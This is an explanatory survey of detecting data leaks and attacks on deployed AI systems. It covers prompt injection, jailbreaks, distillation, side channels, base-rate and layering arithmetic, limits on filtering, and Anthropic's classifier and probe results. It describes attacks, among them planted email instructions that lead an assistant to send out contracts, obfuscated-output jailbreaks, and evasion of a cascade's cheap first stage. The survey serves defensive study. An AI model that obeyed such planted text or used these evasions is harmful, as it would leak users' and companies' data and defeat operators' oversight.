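# Detecting Information Leakage and Adversarial Attacks in Deployed AI Systems

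## What can leak, what counts as an attack, and where detectors sit

Information leakage occurs when information from an AI system reaches someone who should not have it. An adversarial attack uses an input designed to make a model behave in a way its operator does not want. Both problems concern the whole deployed system, which includes the model, its prompts, data sources, tools, logs and users. A detector is any component that scores the data passing through this system, or the activity inside the model, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set limit.

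Most of the systems covered here contain a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage, so it can answer questions and write documents. When software lets the model choose and use tools, such as a mail search or a web browser, the combination is called an agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers on agent security and distinguishes tools that fetch information from tools that change something, for instance by sending an email.

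### The path of one request

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read company mail, search files and send messages. An employee in purchasing asks it to summarise a supplier's emails from this week and draft a reply.

The employee's words are the user input. The software places them after a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions for the assistant, and may add retrieved documents, such as a price list from the file store. All this text forms the context that the model works from. The model then produces a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its settings, in this case for a mail search. Other software runs the search and returns messages, called the tool output, which become part of the context. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe a loop of six steps: receive the prompts,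 retrieve documents, reason about a plan, generate a tool call, run it, and take in the result. The loop repeats until the model has enough information to write its answer. A record of the exchange usually goes into a log.

The model processes all of that text as a single sequence, with only textual separators between the parts, although the sources deserve very different degrees of trust. Wang and colleagues class the developer's and user's prompts as trusted, retrieved documents and training data as partly trusted, and tool output as untrusted. Because the parts are separated only by text, the model can mistake a sentence inside an email for an instruction from the employee. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old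 attack in which a database runs commands hidden in data.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a commercial product similar to the example. According to Microsoft, Copilot adds mail, chats and documents that the user has permission to open to the prompt, sends the result to the model, and stores the exchange in the user's chat history. It also runs what Microsoft calls security, compliance and privacy reviews before the answer reaches the user. The permission rule stops an employee from reading the chief executive's mail through the assistant, but it does not determine where information may go after the assistant has read it with permission.

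Few companies run every part of this path themselves. In the related Copilot Chat, web search sends Bing a few words generated from the prompt. Microsoft notes that Bing operates outside the Microsoft 365 service boundary, though the queries carry no user identifiers. Many applications also reach their model through a gateway, a proxy between the application and the model's provider. Microsoft (2026) reported that one such gateway, built on the LiteLLM software, was compromised.

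### How information leaves

A model can memorise passages of its training data and reproduce them word for word. Vassilev and colleagues credit Nicholas Carlini and colleagues with the first practical demonstration in language models. Carlini's team put artificial, easily recognised strings into training data and recovered them from the trained model. Larger models are more prone to memorisation, and an attacker who already knows part of a record can extract more of it. A company that further trains a model on its own records takes on this risk.

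An answer may reveal data in the current context, such as the system prompt, rows from a database or a document that the system fetched as background. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset.

Information can also leak without appearing in the answer. The mail assistant could leak it in an outgoing message or, less obviously, through a link. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain private data, and that the site receiving the request commonly logs the full address. Software may make the request in the background when it loads an image or previews a link, so the user may never notice it.

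Encrypted traffic can still leak information through the size and timing of its data packets. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) used these patterns to infer the topic of a user's prompt while a model streamed its answer. Across 28 popular models, the attack often scored above 98% on the area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect classifier scores 100%. The eavesdropper must be able to observe the network traffic, and learns only the topic, not the text. Microsoft (2025), where McDonald and Bar Or work, says it has worked with several vendors on mitigations. A detector inside the deployed system has nothing to score, because the eavesdropper sends it no input. Kim and colleagues knew of no comparable study of agents, whose tool calls also leave timing patterns.

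Data can leak from the copies that suppliers hold. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns of leaks from session data in an outside provider's logs, systems that several customers share, and caches that keep earlier computations to save cost. FINOS recommends planting canaries, unique items with no business use, whose appearance elsewhere shows that data has escaped. A supplier that handles no conversations can still leak other data. In November 2025 the analytics firm Mixpanel learned that an attacker had exported data from its systems, including limited information about some of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI said the data included no chats.

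The model itself can also leak. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models, but it can also be used to copy someone else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three rival AI laboratories. Both the count and the attribution come from Anthropic itself.

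### Types of attack

Some attacks involve no language. An attacker alters an image, or an object in front of a camera, so that a classifier mislabels it. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed-limit signs.

Attacks on language models differ partly in who supplies the harmful text. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce what its operator wants it to refuse. In direct prompt injection, the user also supplies the text, but uses it to override the developer's instructions, perhaps to expose the system prompt or misuse a tool. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 dealt with indirect injection and 17 with direct.

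Two other types target the model's contents. Training-data extraction uses queries to recover passages the model has memorised. Model copying uses queries to work out how a model is built or to train an imitation by distillation.

Attacks and leaks can happen separately. For example, an assistant may leak a salary file to a colleague without any attacker involved, because somebody set the file's permissions wrongly. In the mail assistant, though, a single event can be both. Suppose a stranger sends the company an email containing planted instructions. When an employee asks for a summary of the week's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's email along with the rest, treats the planted text as a command, finds a contract in the file store and sends it out. The employee's request was harmless, and the assistant used only permissions it was supposed to have. Kim and colleagues describe a similar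 attack, EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a business email caused an assistant to pass private data to an outside server without any action by the user.

### Where a detector can sit

A defender can notice a leak or an attack at several points. The guardrail in *MAS-Guard* (2026), for example, intercepts user inputs, tool calls, tool results and answers before they take effect. Detectors can also monitor the model's internal states and an account's history. This gives five positions: inputs (including tool results, because the model reads them), internal states, tool calls, answers and account history.

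An input detector checks the user's words, retrieved documents and tool output before the model acts on them, so it cannot take into account what the model does next. Kim and colleagues also point to the unclear boundary between safe and unsafe text as a main source of error. In ordinary email, for example, a supplier and a thief would ask for a signed contract in much the same words.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal numerical values a model computes as it runs. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) takes its safety score from these internal values, whereas a conventional guard model reads the text and writes a verdict. A probe can detect signs of how the model is processing an input before any harmful text appears. But it requires access to the model's internals, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text.

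A detector at the output checks the answer before the user gets it, so it can find a leaked account number whatever caused the leak. It has to wait for the model to write, which adds delay, and it is too late to stop data that has already left through a tool.

A detector at the tool call, where the model's text becomes an action, can examine the recipient, the attachment and the web address. OpenAI describes a check at this point, called Safe Url, that detects when information the assistant learned in a conversation would be sent to a third party. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. For links, an agent may load an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web has already recorded it, since an address that exists independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.

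Account history covers many requests, and sometimes many accounts. Distillation shows up mainly in this history. Anthropic observed prompts that seemed harmless individually but arrived in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Kim and colleagues note that detailed logs improve this kind of detection, but they require more storage and contain more private data that could itself leak.

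An operator gets no warnings from a point in the system that has no detector. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers checks on user input, tool calls, tool responses and output (the two tool checks are still in preview). Microsoft's documentation describes an agent with a violence filter on only user input and output. That agent's tool calls and tool responses are not scanned, and the underlying model's settings don't help because the agent's settings replace them.

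### Error rates and thresholds

Many detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Foundry's content filters work this way. At the "low" setting they flag content of low severity and above, and at "high" they flag only the most severe content.

Two rates describe the result. The true-positive rate is the share of real attacks or leaks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Take an invented test with 1,000 emails, 100 of which carry planted instructions:

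| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless emails | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The true-positive rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 18 out of 900, or 2%. A lower threshold might catch 95 of the attacks but flag 90 harmless emails, which raises the false-positive rate to 10%. Judging a detector requires both rates, since one that flags everything catches every attack. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. In the table, one email in ten is an attack, and 90 of the 108 alarms are real. Where attacks are much rarer, most alarms will be false even if both rates stay the same.

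### Layers

Since every detector misses something, security engineers combine layers of safeguards so that one limits the harm when another fails, an approach usually called defence in depth. Some layers are detectors, while others, such as narrow permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions, do not depend on recognising an attack. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it, and to build the rest of the system accordingly.

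Layered defenses help less when the layers fail together. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detectors based on language models may share weaknesses with the models they monitor. Kim and colleagues warn that one layer can damage another, as when a filter strips out safety instructions that a later check relies on. They also examined six open-source agents and found some form of monitoring in all six, but input screening in only two.

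### Kinds of evidence

Claims about detectors rest on several kinds of evidence. Theory can show what no detector could achieve under stated assumptions, but it is only as relevant as those assumptions. In experiments, researchers know which items are attacks, so they can measure true-positive and false-positive rates. Those rates apply to the attacks tested and may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who learns how the detector works and adjusts to it. Field observation covers real traffic, where nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed, though planting test items in the traffic helps estimate this. Case reports show that a given failure can happen, and often how, but not how frequently, and the company that publishes one has usually chosen what to include. Official guidance records what authorities expect of organisations, and surveys record what organisations say they do and what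 has gone wrong for them, but neither measures how well a detector performs.

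## What theory says about the limits of detection

### Rare attacks and false alarms

In the invented test of 1,000 emails, one email in ten was an attack. Suppose instead that a service handles a million exchanges a day and ten of them are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks, or nine of the ten. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, so only one alarm in roughly 1,100 is real. At a rate of 0.05%, it raises about 500 false alarms, and one alarm in 57 is real.

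The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Let b be the base rate (the share of exchanges that are attacks), t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real, or precision, is

tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

When b is tiny, f largely determines what share of alarms are real. In the example, raising t from 90% to 100% would add one true alarm a day, whereas cutting f from 1% to 0.05% would remove about 9,500 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only nine harmless exchanges in a million. Axelsson made this argument about software that watches computer systems for intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance.

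Test sets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic does, so their results can look much better than those an operator will see. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, recalculates precision for rarer attacks. For one detector at a fixed threshold, 89% of alarms are real when one input in ten is an injection, 43% when it is one in a hundred, and 7% when it is one in a thousand.

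The AUROC, a popular summary score, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so it does not account for the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the agent's runs were attacks. Precision also varied with the type of harmless run, from 11.7% when all of them were ordinary to 3.9% when all of them were difficult cases, so a precision figure means little without a description of the harmless items used to calculate it.

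False alarms also limit what people can usefully review. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, 10,000 alarms a day take about 333 hours to review, the work of more than forty people, while 500 take about 17 hours. With 10,000 alarms, a reviewer who dismissed every one unread would be right 99.9% of the time. Automatically blocking every flagged exchange avoids the review, but the service then refuses 10,000 legitimate exchanges a day.

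Raising the threshold enough to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% would normally make the same detector catch fewer attacks, so an operator who wants to keep catching nine in ten needs a better detector. Catching seven in ten may still be a good trade if staff can then read every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in older security systems, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring the alarms makes the system useless.

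The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that more false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm prompts a callback before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, because attacks make up a larger share of those. In its worked example, a detector with a 90% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 8.3% when one interaction in a thousand is an attack, and 47.6% when one in a hundred is. A cascade, in which a more resource-intensive detector rechecks whatever a lighter one flags, also benefits from a higher base rate. In the million-exchange example, the second detector would check about 10,000 items containing nine attacks, a base rate about 90 times that of the original exchanges.

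### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks succeed (10% of 10%). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this multiplication the claim behind layering, and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Misses need not be independent. Write m1 and m2 for the two miss rates and ρ for the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when both detectors miss exactly the same attacks. The joint miss rate is

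m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives an exact identity for the probability that two layers judging the same input both miss an attack. It is the product of their miss rates, as if they were independent, plus a term for the correlation between their misses. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the correlation is 0.5, the first term is 1% and the second is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5%, so 5.5% of attacks get past both layers.

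Correlation matters more as the layers improve. Two detectors that each miss 1% would together miss 0.01% if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.5 they miss about 0.5%, some fifty times as much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that at worst the pair misses as much as its better layer would alone, which happens when the other layer shares all of that layer's errors. The same paper warns against choosing a layer only because it is different, since a more diverse checker may also make more mistakes. A detector that misses 10% and an unrelated one that misses 60% together miss 6%, slightly more than the 5.5% missed by two 10% detectors with a correlation of 0.5.

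Two detectors can miss the same attacks even if their designs have nothing in common. Suppose both detectors catch the easiest 80% of attacks, and each misses half of the remaining 20%, independently of the other. Each then misses 10% of all attacks, and both miss 5%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI judges each missed 10.5% of harmful agent actions and both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% that independence would predict.

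A second layer also adds false alarms. If either layer can block an item on its own, the combined false-positive rate is the sum of the two rates minus the overlap. Requiring both layers to agree reduces false alarms, but the miss rates then add in the same way, because an attack gets through if either layer misses it. The table shows both rules for two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless items.

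| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlation 0.5 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags | 1% | 5.5% | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| Block only if both flag | 19% | 14.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

If two independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of a million daily exchanges, blocking whatever either one flags raises the number of false alarms from 10,000 a day to almost 20,000. A company that adds detectors one at a time, each with a tolerable false-positive rate, can end up with a system its staff find unusable.

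The formula does not apply directly when one layer rewrites the text before the next layer reads it. The correlation is also specific to a particular collection of attacks, and an adaptive attacker can look for inputs that both layers miss. Yang did not test against such an attacker and warns that the results give no assurance of protection against one.

### Ten image detectors and the theorem that explains them

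Researchers got their first long experience with adaptive attackers from work on image classifiers. An attacker can alter an image so that a classifier mislabels it but a person sees no change. Training classifiers to label such images correctly proved difficult, so many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead, which looked easier.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers. It considered an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows how the detector was trained but has no access to the finished version, and one who has full knowledge of it. Six of the ten were significantly less effective than believed even against the first attacker. Against the attacker with full knowledge, five gave no added robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

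Two detectors in the study show how misleading a test can be when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Both learned from examples to separate altered images from natural ones, and both caught about 98% of such attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade the detectors, every attack succeeded with only about 10% more distortion to the images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, catching 70% of even the attacks designed without knowledge of the detectors meant flagging 40% of the natural images.

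*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect such failures. The proof is a reduction that shows how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier.

The theory starts with a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. The detector is robust at distance ε on a given image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. It can't reject everything, because it must accept the original. Distance can be measured with any metric, so going from one image to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

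Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a cat by at most ε/2. The new classifier must always give a label. It first runs the detector on the altered picture and uses the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

At least one such image exists, because the original cat picture lies within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered picture, and therefore within ε of the original. Within that distance of the original, the detector never accepts an image under the wrong label, so the answer must be "cat". The distance halves because the attacker's change and the classifier's search can each use up half of the range over which the detector is reliable.

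This classifier would be too slow to use. It has to search an enormous number of possible images, and when the detector is a neural network, finding one it accepts is an intractable optimisation problem. Tramèr argues that the construction is still informative because it needs no further training data. The evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A surprisingly good detector therefore implies a surprisingly good, though impractical, classifier. The reduction also works in the other direction, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a slow detector robust at ε.

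Tramèr used the theorem to check claims about 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Miller and colleagues, for example, had claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. If so, their detector would yield a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector's claim covered changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Tramèr considers it much more plausible that the researchers' tests were too weak than that they had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, since most had tested only fixed attacks.

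The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. People easily recognise slightly altered images, so robust classification is presumably possible. The theorem also doesn't cover every attack. It assumes a metric, and Tramèr notes that the usual way of measuring adversarial patches, such as a sticker on an object, is not one. Attacks on language models fit the assumptions even less, because an email with planted instructions is not a small alteration of a harmless email whose correct label everyone knows.

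Image researchers now take adaptive attackers more seriously. *USAD* (2026) tests its statistical detector against an attacker with full access to both the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one neural network to another, also tests attacks that target the classifier and detector together, and repeats the warning that detectors that look reliable against fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. Other work emphasizes generality. *FeatureLens* (2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers and applies a simple classifier, so it needs no access to the model it protects. Better tests make the newer results more credible than those of 2017, but an attack may fail because it is weak, so Tramèr's comparison with the best classifiers remains a useful check.

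### Why filters on text cannot be complete

Text raises a different difficulty, because a filter usually has to judge what a passage means or what someone could do with it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives several arguments that no filter can do this perfectly.

One argument that detection has limits starts from the fact that language models write programs. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a given class, except in trivial cases where all programs qualify or none do. So no filter can decide for every program whether it does something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to real ones, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the practical problem is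 still hard.

A separate argument covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way the user asks for, that the filter can't determine which rewritings the user can undo, and that a disguised version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can recover the original. Under these assumptions, any harmless-looking answer could be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that judges answers by meaning must permit everything or nothing. The conclusion is this extreme because the mere possibility of a disguised text counts as a violation. A practical filter works with probabilities, and an answer that looks like a summary of a supplier's emails is nearly always one. The result also applies only to filters that examine the answer without the user's request. Filters that examine both still face the difficulty of judging programs.

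Glukhov and colleagues also consider a user who collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. Each answer may be permissible on its own, so even a detector that classified each one perfectly would miss the attack. The attack works only if the user already knows how the pieces fit together, which is sometimes the hard part. A detector that checks account history has a better chance than one limited to a single conversation, if it can link the accounts making the requests.

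Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models there are harmful prompts that no filter can tell from harmless ones if the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals when in use. They assume that harmless prompts are varied and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that anyone can make quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation.

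The theorem proves that such models exist but does not establish how common they are. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that an outside body imposing a filter without seeing inside the models needs one that works for all of them, and that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. The assumption about speed is realistic because companies generally use filters much smaller than their main models to limit cost and delay, according to the revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). An operator who uses a smaller filter to save money therefore moves closer to the theorem's conditions.

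Their result for output filters holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. It assumes that the harm in an answer is difficult to recognise, as with a business plan whose damage would appear only after someone carried it out. They note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A leaked account number is much easier to recognise than a subtly discriminatory business plan.

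Two further results concern prompt injection more directly. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study defences that rewrite an input before the model reads it. They prove that no such defence can simultaneously be continuous (treat similar inputs similarly), preserve the system's usefulness and make every output safe. Under their weakest assumptions, they show only that some borderline inputs must pass unchanged. They need stronger assumptions to prove that some clearly unsafe inputs remain. The theorem doesn't cover defences that give up some usefulness. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that perfect prevention is impossible as long as a model represents instructions and data in the same way and nothing enforces a separation between them. These conditions hold for the mail assistant, which takes in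 the employee's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text.

### From worst cases to an attacker's costs

These theorems are all about perfect detection, and a filter with a narrow enough task can do very well without being perfect. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that compared answers with a fixed list of known secrets leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed. The filter only checked whether particular strings were present, so it didn't have to interpret the attack or the answer. Glukhov and colleagues would still object that a check for exact strings can't recognise the same information in another form, so the result is strong evidence about those 15,000 attacks but doesn't guarantee that the filter would stop others. This method also requires listing the secrets in advance, which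 is possible for passwords but much harder for the contents of a company's mail.

For broader tasks, a defender can estimate how much effort or money an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that defenders should aim to make attacks hard enough to deter realistic attackers. It measures the computing effort needed to break a model, which varied up to about fivefold across types of harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the expected cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of the harmful requests in a given area.

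The effort an attack requires can rise a great deal while the impossibility results remain true. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested remained vulnerable. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. These figures measure the combined effect of all of a system's safeguards, not the contribution of detectors alone. They also measure skilled testers' time, and a less skilled attacker may need far longer or give up.

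A detector has more chances to catch an attacker who needs many attempts. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts from one account, and the detector has an independent 5% chance of flagging each one. The attempts would trigger five alarms on average, and the attacker would finish without triggering any about 0.6% of the time. By comparison, 100 harmless exchanges at a false-positive rate of 0.05% would trigger an average of 0.05 alarms. Counting alarms by account can therefore ease the base-rate problem, even with a detector that is weak on single inputs. The advantage shrinks if attackers spread their attempts over many accounts, or if the same harmless users repeatedly set off false alarms, as a security researcher might. It can disappear if attackers practise elsewhere, as Carlini and Wagner's third type of attacker did by using a separately trained substitute until the attack was ready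 for the real detector.

The effort needed to find an attack may also be a poor guide to the effort needed to use it. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort until the operator responds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes this possibility in its simulations and tests whether the resulting risk stays below a set threshold, without requiring safeguards to stop every attempt. Planted instructions in email are also easy to repeat. A sender who reaches 10,000 mail assistants has about 100 successes if their detectors catch 99% of the messages, and a high average effort per success does not reduce the harm to a company whose contracts leak in one of those 100.

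## Experiments with detectors that screen conversations

Developers of large models have built detectors for jailbreaks used to get a few narrow kinds of dangerous help, such as instructions for making biological weapons or breaking into computers. In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI each published detailed tests of such detectors. These detectors have to score every exchange on a busy service, so their running cost matters almost as much as their error rates.

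### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. They are trained using a "constitution", a written description of permitted and restricted content, from which a language model generates harmful and harmless examples. The developer can therefore train a classifier without waiting for real attacks. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used an early version of the training set, which contained about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. Automatic transformations turned prompts into other languages, ciphers or jailbreak formats so that the classifier would learn to recognise disguised requests.

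The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It refused 0.38% of queries on real traffic and required 23% more computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and write that the refusals and the extra computation made the 2025 system hard to deploy.

Two types of attack got past the 2025 design in later tests at Anthropic. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, and the model puts the pieces together. In output obfuscation, the model writes its answer in disguised wording that can look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Output obfuscation exploits a weakness that Glukhov and colleagues identified in filters that examine only the answer.

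Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this sort. An attacker therefore gets less accurate technical help, but since one attack lowered the score much less than the other, there may be a disguise that lowers it even less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the model generates tokens (words and word fragments). Strange wording in an answer is much more suspicious when the prompt asked for it, and a request scattered in pieces is easier to recognise once the model starts to assemble them. The change needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well in the new role. But a larger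 model now had to read every answer, which increased the computation needed for screening by half.

### Saving money with a cascade

To reduce compute, the team added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the larger one, which decides whether to refuse. Because the smaller classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, its threshold can be low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange and the smaller one uses a third of that, the two together use an average of 0.33 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so it was the obvious place to look for further savings. With newer underlying models and engineering improvements, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone.

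In their earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can reliably fool the low-compute first stage avoids the stronger classifier entirely. Some of their cascades did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the weak first stage removed many more false alarms than true ones. But the study used a fixed collection of attacks, and nobody was trying to fool the first stage.

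### Linear probes

An even cheaper first stage uses work that the protected model has already done. For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, one list per layer, on the way to predicting what comes next. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · h_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here h_t is the list of internal values at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and z_t is the raw score. The second formula turns the raw score into a probability of harm, so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 4 gives 0.98. On Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, about 21,000 times as many.

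Scores for single tokens are erratic, so Cunningham and colleagues average them over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

A window of about 16 tokens worked best. If one token in the window scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the isolated spike raises no alarm. The window is used in training, but in deployment the system blends each new score into a running average, which requires storing only one number.

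The labels caused a harder problem. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token, before the rest of the exchange exists. Suppose two exchanges open with the same question about chemistry, and only one of them turns into a request for a weapon. Standard training would treat the opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would settle on a probability of 0.5 for an opening that is in fact harmless. The team's remedy was to give the tokens unequal weights in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

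L = Σ a_t · ℓ(y, p̄_t), where a_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

Here y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), p̄_t is the probability computed from the averaged score, and ℓ is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. The setting τ controls how unequal the weights a_t are. At τ = 1, which the team used, a token with an averaged score of 4 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −3. In a harmful exchange, the loss then depends mostly on the tokens that reveal the harm and very little on the innocent opening. In a harmless exchange, any token with a high score dominates the loss, so training strongly discourages false alarms. This suits a system in which a single flag cuts off the rest of an answer.

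The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe needed all the model's layers to do this well, and it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The probe and the separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either detector alone, while averaging two separate classifiers brought only a modest gain. This pattern is expected, because combining detectors helps less when they miss the same attacks, and it is a good reason to combine detectors that work from different kinds of data.

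In the final system, the probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system for a month starting December 1, 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic in which a detector's results don't affect users. The system flagged 0.05% of queries.

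### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key points. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a serious vulnerability, and one that succeeded on all eight counted as a universal jailbreak.

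| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Rate per million queries | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
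| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

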